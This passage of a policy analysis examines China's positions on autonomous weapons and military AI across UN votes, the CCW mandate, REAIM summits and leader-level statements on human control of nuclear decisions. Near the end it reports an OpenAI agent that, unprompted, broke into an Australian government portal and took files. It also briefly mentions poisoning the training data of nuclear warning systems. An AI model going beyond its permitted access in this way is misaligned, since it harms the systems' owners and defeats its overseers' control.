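| First Committee, 6 November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Abstained |
| General Assembly, 1 December 2025 (resolution 80/57) | 164 | 6 | 7 | Not shown by the totals |
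| Autumn 2026 | 163 | | | Not shown by the total |

The first resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views on autonomous weapons. More than 100 countries already considered a new treaty necessary, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). Russia said it would vote against the resolution as a whole and against several of its paragraphs separately, according to United Nations records. China did not vote against the resolution or those paragraphs.

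China abstained when the UN General Assembly voted on the resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). Of the other permanent members of the Security Council, Britain, France and the United States voted for it and Russia voted against it. India, Israel, Iran, Türkiye, Ukraine, Poland and the three Baltic states also abstained.

In November 2025 the United States changed sides and voted no with Russia, while China abstained again, Mako reports. The draft resolution called on the CCW to complete its elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations", according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025).

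China's preference for the CCW does not easily explain its abstention, since the resolution asked the CCW to do the work. China's statement to the same committee, published eight days earlier, suggests a better explanation. China wanted consensus on characterisation and scope before any negotiation, and a resolution that anticipated negotiations would have pressed it to move faster. China may also have wanted to avoid being grouped with either Russia or the states pressing for a treaty, but that is a guess.

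The official catalogue page for resolution 80/57, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), appears to contradict all this by listing China and Russia among the additional sponsors, but the listing is almost certainly a mistake. Russia had voted against the draft in committee less than a month before, and the note on sponsors refers to the record of a different meeting from the one at which the Assembly adopted the resolution.

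Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives the latest total in its title, but that total doesn't show whether China was among the supporters. A Chinese vote in favour in 2026 would be the first real change in its position in New York since the series of resolutions began.

The Assembly has also adopted resolutions on AI in the military domain as a whole, which call for even less. The first, in 2024, requested views, and China submitted its own the following April. The follow-up had 63 co-sponsors by the time the Netherlands introduced it, according to a United Nations transcript. It proposed three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026 and, the Netherlands said, presumed no "fixed endpoint". China took part in the processes these resolutions set up, however it voted on them, but taking part did not commit it to any rule.

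### Is the CCW the right place?

China told the CCW parties in November 2025 that the convention is the "most appropriate forum" for autonomous weapons, and listed "adhering to consensus-building" among its proposals for the convention's future (China (2025)). The United States, Russia, Britain and Japan also defend the CCW. China does not boycott other forums. It was among the first states to speak at consultations held outside the CCW in May 2025, according to the speakers' list in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025).

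According to Mako, China prefers the CCW because the countries most likely to build autonomous weapons are in it. Rules that the United States, Russia and China have all rejected would mainly bind states that have no such weapons.

The history of landmines gives this argument some support. Governments dissatisfied with the CCW's rules on mines negotiated the 1997 ban outside the convention, without the great powers. More than 160 states joined the ban, but Russia, China and the United States did not. In 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania decided to leave the treaty because neighbouring Russia had never accepted it. Four of those five had also abstained on the 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons, presumably because of Russia as well.

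Critics answer that consensus has turned into a veto. Panama said so at the September 2026 meeting and called it inadmissible that more than ten years of discussion had produced no negotiations. Sri Lanka said that consensus matters but should not stand in the way of progress. After the November conference, Løvold concluded that states serious about rules would have to seek them elsewhere. The mine ban also supports the critics' case. Despite its gaps, within a few years it ended production and export in most of the countries that had made mines, while the CCW was still regulating fences and self-destruct timers for them.

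The consensus rule protects a state's influence over the standard itself. It is sometimes defended as a protection for states that do not want to be bound, but they don't need it for that, because a treaty binds only the governments that join it. If a majority of countries in New York adopted a treaty banning weapons that target people, China could stay out and remain legally free to build them, but it would face a public definition of "unacceptable" much wider than its own.

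China's defence of the CCW would be more persuasive if China had used the forum to press for what it says it wants. A government that sincerely believes rules must include the military powers can still lobby them, table drafts and use some of its influence to get a result. Russia is a close partner of China's, yet no account of the conference mentions China urging it to accept the word "negotiate", though China could have done so in private. In March 2026, Mako predicted that Chinese delegates would keep asking for mature conditions while leaving room for the PLA's own plans, and the September statements match his prediction.

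### What the mandate asks of China before 2028

Officials and campaigners immediately disagreed about what the conference had achieved. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the glass might be half empty. The Russian state agency Sputnik (2026) reported in *各國同意兩年內制定監管致命自主武器協議* that the conference president said the coming work would clarify which weapons humanitarian law prohibits and which it allows states to regulate. This distinction is close to China's own two tiers, but the mandate does not guarantee it, because the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was removed from the text during the last night.

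The duty to "elaborate" falls on the 128 parties together. On a generous reading of the decision, China must not obstruct the work in bad faith. It will also be expected to attend and to pay its share of the costs, which it says it always does. It does not have to propose a text, accept anyone else's, or agree that the result should be binding. Because the parties must agree on the instrument by consensus, China can refuse any sentence in it.

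This is weaker than even the vague duty to negotiate in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, because the decision is not a treaty and the CCW parties removed the word "negotiate". A government accused of stalling can therefore say that it never promised to negotiate.

The deadline is the only part that outsiders can check, by seeing whether an instrument exists by 2028. If there isn't one, they may not be able to tell who was responsible, because the decisive meetings in 2026 took place off camera. Obstruction also carries little penalty. Russia held up the agenda on the first day of the conference and still got most of what it wanted on the last day.

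The mandate contains no moratorium, so the PLA may design, test, buy and field autonomous weapons throughout the two years of talks, subject only to the law that already applied to it when the talks began.

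## Why did China endorse the first REAIM text and not the next two?

China could block a text in Geneva, but at the REAIM summits it could only decide whether to endorse one. It endorsed the Call to Action in The Hague in February 2023. It declined to endorse the Blueprint for Action in Seoul in September 2024 and the Pathways to Action in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. None of these texts is legally binding, so endorsing one could create at most a political commitment.

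### Who endorsed each text

Counts of endorsing countries vary with the date, because governments could add their names after a summit ended. On the closing day in The Hague, 16 February 2023, the Dutch foreign minister announced more than 60 endorsing countries (Hoekstra, *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event*, 2023). A month later, *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* (2023), published by GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, gave a lower figure of 57, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia.

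The Blueprint had 61 supporters on 10 September 2024, the day the Seoul summit ended, according to The Readable's *Full statement* (2024), which reprints the text. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* reports that 96 countries attended the summit and 30, including China, did not sign.

Support then fell at the A Coruña summit, where only 35 of the 85 countries present had endorsed the Pathways by the close on 5 February 2026, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, puts the total at 40 by 26 February. *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), an undated list from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has 45 names. The United States had endorsed both earlier texts but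 joined China in declining this one.

### From recognising risks to keeping records

The table compares the Call to Action from REAIM (2023), the Blueprint and the Pathways to Action from REAIM (2026).

| Subject | Call to Action, 2023 | Blueprint for Action, 2024 | Pathways to Action, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human responsibility | "We will work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable" | Responsibility and accountability "can never be transferred to machines" | States and individuals remain accountable for "both actions and omissions" |
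| Chain of command | Nothing | Discuss "clear accountability frameworks" | Encourage "clear chains of command and control" |
| Risk assessment | "Recognise the need to assess the risks" | Encourage "appropriate risk reduction measures" | Consider assessments before deployment and update them regularly |
| Testing | Premature adoption without enough testing may cause harm | Discuss "rigorous testing and evaluation" | Promote robust testing, make it part of procurement and link each system to the uses it was tested for |
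| Training | Personnel should understand the systems, which requires training | Discuss "comprehensive training programs" | Give personnel a "structured training and familiarisation phase before operational use" |
| Legal review of weapons | Nothing | Encourage effective procedures | Conduct reviews |
| Records | Nothing | Personnel should be able to trace what a system produces | Maintain audit trails and ways to report incidents |

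Suppose an army buys software that recommends targets to its gun crews. A government that had endorsed only the Call to Action would have recognised that someone should assess the risks. A government that followed the Pathways would test the software for that particular use, have lawyers review it and train the crews before their first operation. It would keep a record that investigators could use after a strike that went wrong, and know which officer was responsible. An inspector with access to the army's files could check most of this.

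The later texts were more specific but no more binding. Everything in the Pathways follows an invitation to "all stakeholders, as applicable", which covers companies and universities as well as governments. Under the clause on risk, governments need only "consider" assessments and could decide against them. Governments share information voluntarily, and only "where consistent with national security". In Seoul, the endorsers mostly committed to further discussion. RSIS's *The REAIM "Blueprint for Action" Needs Skin in the Game* (2025) called the Blueprint a step forward from the Call, but one that would achieve little unless countries paid to carry it out.

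The Pathways could also have been more demanding. An expert commission set up by the first summit had recommended a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue and a central network of experts. RSIS found none of these in the final text.

### What China took on in The Hague

The Call to Action is the vaguest of the three texts, but it contains the most direct promise. In it, China and the other endorsers say "we will work to ensure" that people remain responsible for decisions when using AI. This is a political commitment but not a concrete obligation, because it promises only effort, and outsiders cannot see how hard the PLA is trying. It also added little to China's existing commitments, because China had already accepted in the CCW's 2019 guiding principles that accountability cannot pass to a machine.

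The endorsers also said they were "committed to continuing the global dialogue" on responsible military AI. This is the easiest promise to check, and China has kept it so far. It sent delegations to Seoul and A Coruña, and its disarmament ambassador spoke at the UN's informal exchanges in June 2026.

In most of the other clauses, the endorsers recognise something or invite others to act. They invited states to develop national frameworks for responsible military AI, for example, but did not promise to write their own. The Dutch hosts did not ask for much either. Their *REAIM 2023 Endorsing Countries and Territories* (Government of the Netherlands, 2023) says the listed countries "underline the need" to put the subject higher on the political agenda. Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, objected that states could develop military AI in any way they liked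 as long as they could call it responsible (quoted in iTnews Asia, *Nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI*).

China did not withdraw from anything it had accepted in the Call when it declined the Blueprint and the Pathways, because both texts build on the Call without replacing it. China also repeated the Call's main point in April 2025, when its Ministry of Foreign Affairs described people as the "final subject of responsibility" in a submission to the UN.

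### The American declaration

On the day the Hague summit closed, the United States presented its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which China has not joined. The declaration had 32 endorsers by 1 November 2023. Wang reported 45 in mid-November (*US-led AI declaration responsible military use sees 45 countries join, not China*), and Vergun (2023) reported 47 on 22 November (*U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*).

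AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023) reproduces the declaration's ten measures. Under these measures, senior officials should oversee the most consequential systems. Militaries should clearly define each system's uses and test it throughout its life. Users should have enough training to resist automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too readily. Militaries should also have safeguards against failure, such as the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

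The measures list what states "should" do, but under the declaration endorsing states "will" implement them and "release appropriate information" about how. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, stress that the declaration creates no new legal obligation. Steene, a Pentagon adviser, helped develop the declaration. They also explain that the auditing measure lets a country's own defence staff, but not outsiders, examine its systems. Even so, the declaration is firmer than any REAIM text, because the endorsers commit their own armed forces to a list of practices.

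China had recommended many of the same practices to all countries in its 2021 position paper, including training operators and making sure weapons can be stopped, so it would probably have had little trouble with the subject matter. But joining would have turned its recommendations into promises about the PLA. It would also have brought China into a group that Washington had convened, whose members planned to meet and refine the measures among themselves.

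### Official reasons and newspaper reasons

Chinese officials gave no public reason for either refusal in the statements that followed the two summits. After Seoul, the state-run Global Times complained in *Chinese delegation elaborates on China's principles of AI governance at summit* (2024) that Reuters and other foreign media had "hyped" China's decision. The article quotes Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning on the principles the delegation had presented. It also describes a speech in which the head of the delegation, Ma Shengkun, encouraged all countries to strengthen risk assessment and personnel training. The Blueprint includes both subjects, so China presumably did not object to them.

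The ministry's account of its delegation's speech in A Coruña, which Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* gives in English, doesn't explain the decision either. Geopolitechs does report an explanation from Jin Liang, a reporter at Beijing Daily, the newspaper of the city's Communist Party committee. Jin wrote that China had doubts about vague terms such as "responsible use", that the framework did nothing to offset the advantages of countries that had started early, and that China feared the text would entrench Western dominance. According to Jin, China also needed room to develop and deploy military AI without unreasonable rules because it was catching up quickly.

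A party newspaper is unlikely to publish reasons that would embarrass officials, so the article is some evidence of official thinking. But it is a reporter's analysis and doesn't commit the Foreign Ministry to anything.

Jin's reasons also conflict, since principles too vague to have any practical force can hardly restrict Chinese research. Jin treats the two absent powers differently too, presenting the American wish for flexibility as an attempt to preserve dominance and the Chinese wish as a defence of sovereignty.

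### Which explanation fits best?

A good explanation has to account for the change after 2023. Several common explanations describe attitudes that China already held when it endorsed the Call to Action.

**A preference for the UN** is one possible explanation. China's representative in The Hague, Tan Jian, told the summit that countries should work through the United Nations, iTnews Asia reported, but China still endorsed the text. The preference could have mattered more by 2026, because the UN by then had its own discussions on military AI. The General Assembly passed its first resolution on the subject in December 2024, three months after the Seoul summit.

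The second followed on 1 December 2025, by 167 votes to 5 with 5 abstentions. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) lists the United States among the opponents. China is not listed among the opponents or the abstainers, so it probably voted in favour. The Netherlands and South Korea, the founders of REAIM, sponsored the text. China therefore seems to have accepted their text at the UN two months before it declined the one in A Coruña.

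However, that resolution only arranged three days of informal talks, which made it easy to accept in any forum. On the same day, China abstained on the Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons, which anticipated negotiations. UN sponsorship was therefore not enough to win China's vote for a text that could lead to rules.

**Distrust of Western-led groups** also goes back to the first summit. A month after The Hague, Zhu and Su (2023) wrote in the Tsinghua University report *人工智能全球安全治理的发展态势与新动向* that the United States and Europe were using "soft rules" to gain an advantage and building "small circles" that excluded China. They saw American talk of "responsible AI" as a bid to lead in setting international rules. They also objected to a Pentagon official's remark that neither China nor Russia had publicly described how it made sure its military AI was safe, arguing that the American army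 had simply had more time and experience to write its rules. Zhu and Su are scholars and do not speak for the government, but their report shows that such suspicions were already circulating when China endorsed the Call.

The Seoul Blueprint gave China new grounds for distrust. It named the American declaration among the initiatives that its endorsers acknowledged, so China would have given some recognition to a group it had stayed out of by endorsing the text. Another paragraph called for measures to keep "irresponsible actors" from acquiring harmful military AI. China might have read that as support for American export controls, although the same paragraph protected access to AI for civilian purposes.

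These grounds mostly did not apply in A Coruña. The United States did not endorse the Pathways, which cites the UN resolutions and does not mention the American declaration. The endorsers included non-Western countries such as Kenya, Ghana, Senegal, Morocco and Pakistan, one of China's closest military partners.

**Freedom to develop weapons** does little to explain China's refusals, because endorsing the later two texts would not have taken away its right to build anything. None of the three texts bans a weapon or limits how many an army may have, and the Blueprint stresses that work on responsible AI should not hamper research.

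By not endorsing the Pathways, China avoided questions about its own practices. A government that endorses the text can expect others to ask which official coordinates its policy on responsible AI, how it reviews new weapons and whether it keeps audit trails, since the text names all of these. A vague answer would be embarrassing. China publishes very little about its weapon reviews, so it would have found such questions harder to answer than most endorsers would.

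More specific duties are therefore the best explanation for China's refusal in 2026. Dawn reported that Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research who advised on the process, said some participants were uneasy about endorsing more concrete policies. She did not name China, and other governments had other worries. Several delegates blamed uncertainty about relations between the United States and Europe. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear accepting them if their rivals do not.

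China's refusal in Seoul is harder to explain, because the Blueprint asked for little more than discussion of most practical measures. One of its twenty paragraphs was a new one on human control of nuclear weapons, which Fortune's headline, *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024), made sound like the main point of the text, although Xi Jinping agreed with Joe Biden on a similar principle two months later. The references to the American declaration and to "irresponsible actors" are at least as likely to have deterred China, but Chinese officials, who alone could settle the question, have not done so.

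### China's own promises in A Coruña

Li Chijiang, deputy head of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, spoke for China at the 2026 summit about "human-centered military artificial intelligence". China had already used the phrase 以人为本的军事人工智能 in its 2025 submission to the UN, where the official English version has "people-centered". In both places it means roughly that people stay responsible, military AI complies with humanitarian law and "relevant" weapon systems remain under human control. The phrase doesn't distinguish China's position from that of the countries that endorsed the Seoul text, because those countries also wanted AI to be "human-centric".

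Li addressed most of this to all countries, as China had done in 2021, but he also said three things about what China itself would do. It would advance "military intelligentization", the Chinese term for building AI into the armed forces. It would also refrain from an AI arms race with other countries and "maintain policy transparency". He said all this would be in line with global military trends, China's security needs and the practical requirements of its armed forces.

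| Question | Build AI into the armed forces | Avoid an AI arms race | Keep policy transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | China | China | China |
| What must China do or not do? | Continue to adopt military AI, at no stated pace | Unclear, because Li did not define an arms race | Publish something, but Li did not say what or when |
| Under what conditions? | Global trends and China's own view of its needs | The same | The same |
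| Can others check? | Partly, from parades, purchases and exercises | Hardly, without an agreed definition | Partly: others can read what China publishes but cannot tell what it leaves out |
| What follows from a breach? | Nothing, since no other country would complain | Criticism | Criticism |

The clearest of these statements is that China will put more AI into its forces. It announces a course of action, and outsiders can see much of the result, but it doesn't restrain anyone. China's rivals would be relieved if China failed to carry it out.

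The promise about an arms race repeats the one in the white paper of November 2025 and is no easier to check.

Transparency is the most promising of the three, because a government can publish a policy without revealing how a weapon works. But China's position papers already describe its policy in general terms, so Beijing could claim that they provided the "policy transparency" Li promised. The promise does not cover how many autonomous weapons the PLA has, how they performed in tests or what happens when one fails.

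None of the statements is likely to legally bind China, because Li's post does not by itself authorize him to commit the state, and the wording is too loose anyway. Other governments can still hold China to the speech politically, since its Foreign Ministry published an account of it.

Under the Pathways, which China declined to endorse in A Coruña, policy transparency could include publishing national principles, oversight arrangements, and an army's methods for legal reviews and risk assessments. China could publish these without endorsing the text or admitting inspectors. If it promised to publish them by a certain date, anyone could check whether it had.

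## What did Xi agree with Biden and Trump about human control?

Xi Jinping met Joe Biden in Lima on 16 November 2024, shortly before Donald Trump returned to office. The White House reported that Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Seoul Blueprint, which China had declined two months earlier, covered the same subject.

### The Lima sentence

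China had never made this statement before, according to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). China had reportedly spent months resisting any talks on nuclear arms, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*.

The Chinese and American versions of the sentence match closely, and agreement between separately published accounts is the best evidence that both governments accepted the wording. Two years after the meeting, China's state broadcaster reported in CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026) that the two heads of state had affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Chinese word for "should" is *ying*, which Li Song also used throughout his 2021 presentation in Geneva.

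In the American readout's second sentence on military AI, the leaders stressed the need to consider the risks carefully and to "develop AI technology in the military field in a prudent and responsible manner". This is a Chinese stock phrase that appears in the 2021 position paper and Xi's 2023 Initiative, and *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian At the Thematic Debate* (Shen, 2025) lists it first among China's principles for military AI. Each government decides for itself what is prudent, so the sentence added nothing to what China had been telling other countries for three years.

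Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that nobody feared an imminent handover of nuclear weapons to AI in either country, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons*. He said both countries were nuclear powers and leaders in AI, and that human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons was "a good place to start".

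The sentence restated existing US policy. GZERO Media noted that the Biden administration had addressed the subject in a national security memorandum the month before, and that US policy explicitly ruled out leaving nuclear launch decisions to AI. China had not said this publicly before, but the word "maintain" implies that people were already in control. China's nuclear forces answer to the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, so the power he promised to keep in human hands was largely his own.

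The leaders spoke only of human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but press reports made the agreement sound broader. Free Malaysia Today wrote that neither country would turn over "control of nuclear weapons" to AI programmes, which would also cover much of what happens before and after that decision.

### Which steps of a launch does it cover?

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the network of sensors, computers, people and radio links a state uses to run its nuclear forces. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* lists several NC3 functions, including situational awareness, planning, decision-making, managing forces and executing commands. AI could help with any of these.

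Suppose a country's satellites detect possible incoming missiles during a crisis. The table lists the steps from the first signal to a retaliatory strike. The last column introduces a broader promise that the United States, Britain and France made in 2022.

| Step | What happens | What AI could do | Does the Lima sentence require human control? | Does the 2022 wording? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Satellites and radars record heat and movement | Filter out sunlight, fires and clouds | No | Yes, if the step is "critical" |
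| Warning | A warning centre flags a possible launch | Classify the signal as a missile | No | Yes, if critical |
| Assessment | Officers judge who is attacking, with what and where | Estimate the likelihood of an attack and its targets | No | Yes, if critical |
| Options | Staff prepare possible responses | Draft and rank them | No | Yes, if critical |
| Decision | A leader orders a strike or refuses to | Recommend one, or in theory choose | Yes | Yes |
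| Transmission | Officers authenticate the order and send it | Pick the route and the units | Not clearly | Yes, if critical |
| Delivery | Crews launch the missiles | Run the launch sequence and guide the missile | Not clearly | Yes, if critical |

A government could fully automate the first four steps and still keep its word, as long as a person made the choice in the fifth. But that person's choice depends heavily on what the first four steps produced.

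A calculation with invented figures shows how much. Say that on an ordinary day the chance of a nuclear attack is one in a million. The warning software catches 99 per cent of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. When it reports an attack, the probability that the attack is real is

0.99 × 0.000001 ÷ (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.0001) ≈ 0.0098,

or about one per cent. Some ninety-nine alarms in a hundred would be false, although the software almost never misses an attack. In a severe crisis, when the chance of an attack that day might be one in a thousand, the same alarm would be right about 91 per cent of the time. Somebody therefore has to judge the political situation as well as the signal. A leader who sees only "attack detected, 99 per cent" has control over the decision in the formal sense, and has very little idea of what the number means.

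The software's error rate is also hard to know. RSIS points out that developers have little data to train or test AI for nuclear command, so a system that does well in simulations may fail in a real emergency. An adversary could tamper with the training data, for example to make the system ignore a particular threat. Officers under pressure may also trust a machine's recommendation because it looks more objective than a colleague's. If one country uses AI to shorten each step, a rival may feel obliged to shorten its own, which leaves both leaders less time to decide.

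An American incident shows the same problem with lower stakes. CCTV News, relaying a CNN report from September 2026, said US forces had prepared to intercept and board a merchant ship because an intelligence analyst's chatbot had misidentified its cargo as nuclear material. Just before the operation, an officer rechecked the intelligence report and found that AI had helped to write it. People were making the decisions throughout, but they nearly acted on a mistake the chatbot had made several steps earlier.

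The Lima sentence also does not specify when the decision takes place. A government could build a system that launches nuclear weapons automatically if it detects nuclear explosions on the country's territory and loses contact with the country's leaders. If a leader switched the system on in a crisis, one could argue that a person had decided to use nuclear weapons under conditions set in advance, or that the machine had decided, because it alone determined whether those conditions were met. States similarly disagree about whether an attack by an autonomous weapon begins when someone activates the weapon or when it selects a target.

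### The broader promise of 2022

In August 2022, at a conference of the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France said they would keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions on using nuclear weapons. This wording covers the sensors, warnings and advice that inform a decision, as well as the order and the launch that execute it.

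This wording has gaps too. Each government decides which actions are "critical", and "involvement" could mean an officer glancing at a screen. None of the three ruled out AI in its warning systems. But the promise covers the steps where a machine is most likely to mislead a leader, and the three governments wrote it as a statement of what they would do.

The Seoul Blueprint used nearly the same wording in September 2024. China declined to endorse it, then accepted the narrower Lima sentence two months later. China may have objected to the words "informing and executing" because it wanted to use AI in early warning, a capability it is improving, and the sequence fits that explanation but does not establish it. China had other possible reasons to decline the Blueprint, including the document's reference to an American declaration that China had not joined. The White House may also have suggested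 the shorter sentence itself, because Sullivan wanted a "straightforward proposition" to start with.

### China abstains at the United Nations

A year after Lima, on 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly took up the wider question by adopting the resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). In its first operative paragraph, the Assembly "demands" human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that contain AI. That covers everything in the table above, except perhaps the missile's flight.

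In the second paragraph, the Assembly urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies "explicitly affirming and operationalizing" this control and stating that such systems will not start a decision on nuclear use by themselves. The Lima sentence would not be enough, since it affirms a principle without explaining how either country applies it.

The Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. China, India and Pakistan abstained, and the other six nuclear-armed states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea) voted against it. The resolution is only a recommendation, although it uses the verb "demands".

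RSIS reports that the United States, Britain and France objected because the text did not reflect the benefits AI could bring to nuclear command, and that China's reasoning was similar. Russia objected because it thought the nuclear powers should discuss the subject among themselves first. A government that thinks AI may benefit nuclear command presumably wants to keep the option of using it there, and the Lima sentence leaves China free to do so at every step except the decision to use nuclear weapons.

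In the resolution's preamble, the Assembly also took note of the Chinese and American affirmation from Lima, quoted it and urged other states to make similar declarations. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) records separate votes on the passage about AI's technical limitations, such as hallucinations, and on the one that put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026, but none on the Lima passage. Opponents of the resolution therefore seem to have objected less to the Lima sentence than to those two passages.

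ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), a commentary from an Indian think tank, describes the resolution as a cautious step towards reducing risk, held back by rivalry and uneven commitments among the nuclear powers. China's commitment is one of the narrower ones. But China abstained, while six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted no, and its abstention leaves it free to support a later text.

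### Beijing and Washington, 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) describes the trip as the first visit to China by an American president in nine years. He and Xi agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, according to CCTV News. They did not announce a new rule on weapons.

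According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), they also agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". In arms control, strategic stability usually means that neither side has a reason to strike first with nuclear weapons. Here the phrase describes the whole relationship, including trade, so it should not be read as a nuclear promise. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a Stanford University forum, describes the founding of joint boards on trade and investment as one of the summit's more profound and less noticed results.

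Xi pressed the issue of human control at the Washington summit in September. He urged safeguards on AI while Trump resisted curbs, according to the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). On AI, the summit produced a dialogue on risks and benefits, with a session due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises and on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), which called the one-page Chinese statement light on details.

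The channel is the closest thing to a concrete obligation from any of the leaders' meetings, because creating one is a definite act and both governments announced it. Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, told CCTV News that as far as he knew the channel was already working by early October. But the governments did not publicly define an AI incident or promise to report one within a set time, and outsiders may never learn whether anyone used the channel.

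People have compared the channel to the hotline between Moscow and Washington. After struggling to exchange messages quickly during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet Union and the United States signed a memorandum on a direct link in June 1963 and opened the link that August. The hotline was valuable because a leader could explain an ambiguous event before the other side reacted, though it did not limit any weapons.

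AI is likely to cause ambiguous incidents. CCTV News describes one from June 2026, when an OpenAI agent that was collecting health data broke into an Australian government portal, took internal files and tried to write to the server. No person had told it to do so. If an American agent did the same to a Chinese military hospital, Beijing might suspect an American intelligence service, and a quick message could prevent retaliation. But OpenAI noticed the Australian intrusion only in August and told Australia on 10 September, so for most of the summer the American government might have had nothing to pass on through a channel.

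The channel could also help with military accidents, such as a drone that crosses a border because its software failed, but it would do little about a weapon that works as intended. Neither the channel nor the planned memorandum requires human control.

### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two leaders had reached an understanding on military AI. He called it one of the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia and said that competition between the US and China would not affect it.

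Lawder and Chiacu quote Bessent giving three versions of what the leaders agreed. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI). He then said that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", and later in the interview that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

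These are three different rules, as a few cases show.

| Case | People involved in "any military decisions" | No autonomy in "major military actions" | No "major military operation" launched without a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear strike | Person required | Person required | Person required |
| A general orders 300 drones to attack, and each drone picks its own target | Person required for each choice of target | Unclear, because a person started the attack but software chose the targets | The general's order is enough |
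| One loitering munition picks its own target | Person required | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
| A ship's gun fires at incoming missiles in automatic mode | Person required, though there may be no time | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
| AI agents shut down part of an enemy's power grid | Person required | Depends on whether this is a major military action | Depends on whether this is a major military operation |

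The first rule would require armies to change how they use many existing weapons. The third would require almost no change, since no army is likely to let software start a war or an offensive without an order. Bessent was speaking in an interview, not reading a text, so any one of his phrases is weak evidence of what the leaders agreed. But two of his three versions contain the word "major", which suggests that the leaders had large operations in mind, if they discussed human control in these terms.

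"Involved" is also a weaker word than "control", since an officer who passes on a machine's recommendation is involved in an attack but may not control it. For nuclear weapons, the understanding Bessent described would therefore require less than the Lima sentence, although it covers many more kinds of force.

China's account, a Xinhua readout that the country's internet regulator republished the same day, is different. In its one sentence on AI, Xi says that China and the United States should communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI safety risks, and ensure that AI always remains under human control. He does not mention weapons, armed forces or military decisions. China Military Online, the PLA's news site, carried the same text without adding a military reference.

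China's readout presents human control of AI as something Xi recommended to both countries, and it records no response from Trump. It has separate paragraphs for what Xi said, what Trump said and what the two sides agreed, and human control appears only in Xi's. Trump's paragraph mentions super intelligence only as a field for cooperation, alongside agriculture and energy. The paragraph on what both sides agreed does not mention AI. They agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship and carry out the leaders' existing understandings.

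Xi may still have agreed to what Bessent described. Governments leave things out of readouts, and Chinese diplomats have said similar things about weapons for years, so Xi would have had little reason to refuse. Xi also referred to "AI" without qualification, which includes military AI. Taken literally, his sentence is broader than Bessent's, because he asked for control over every use of AI at all times.

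American accounts of what China has agreed to call for some caution, though. After the September summit, the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In the Chinese readout from Shenzhen eight weeks later, Trump uses the new term but Xi still says "artificial intelligence". Either China had agreed to less than the White House thought, or it did not think the agreement applied to its own wording.

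Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work in practice. For now, the only source for the military part is the US Treasury secretary.

### What legal status does a readout have?

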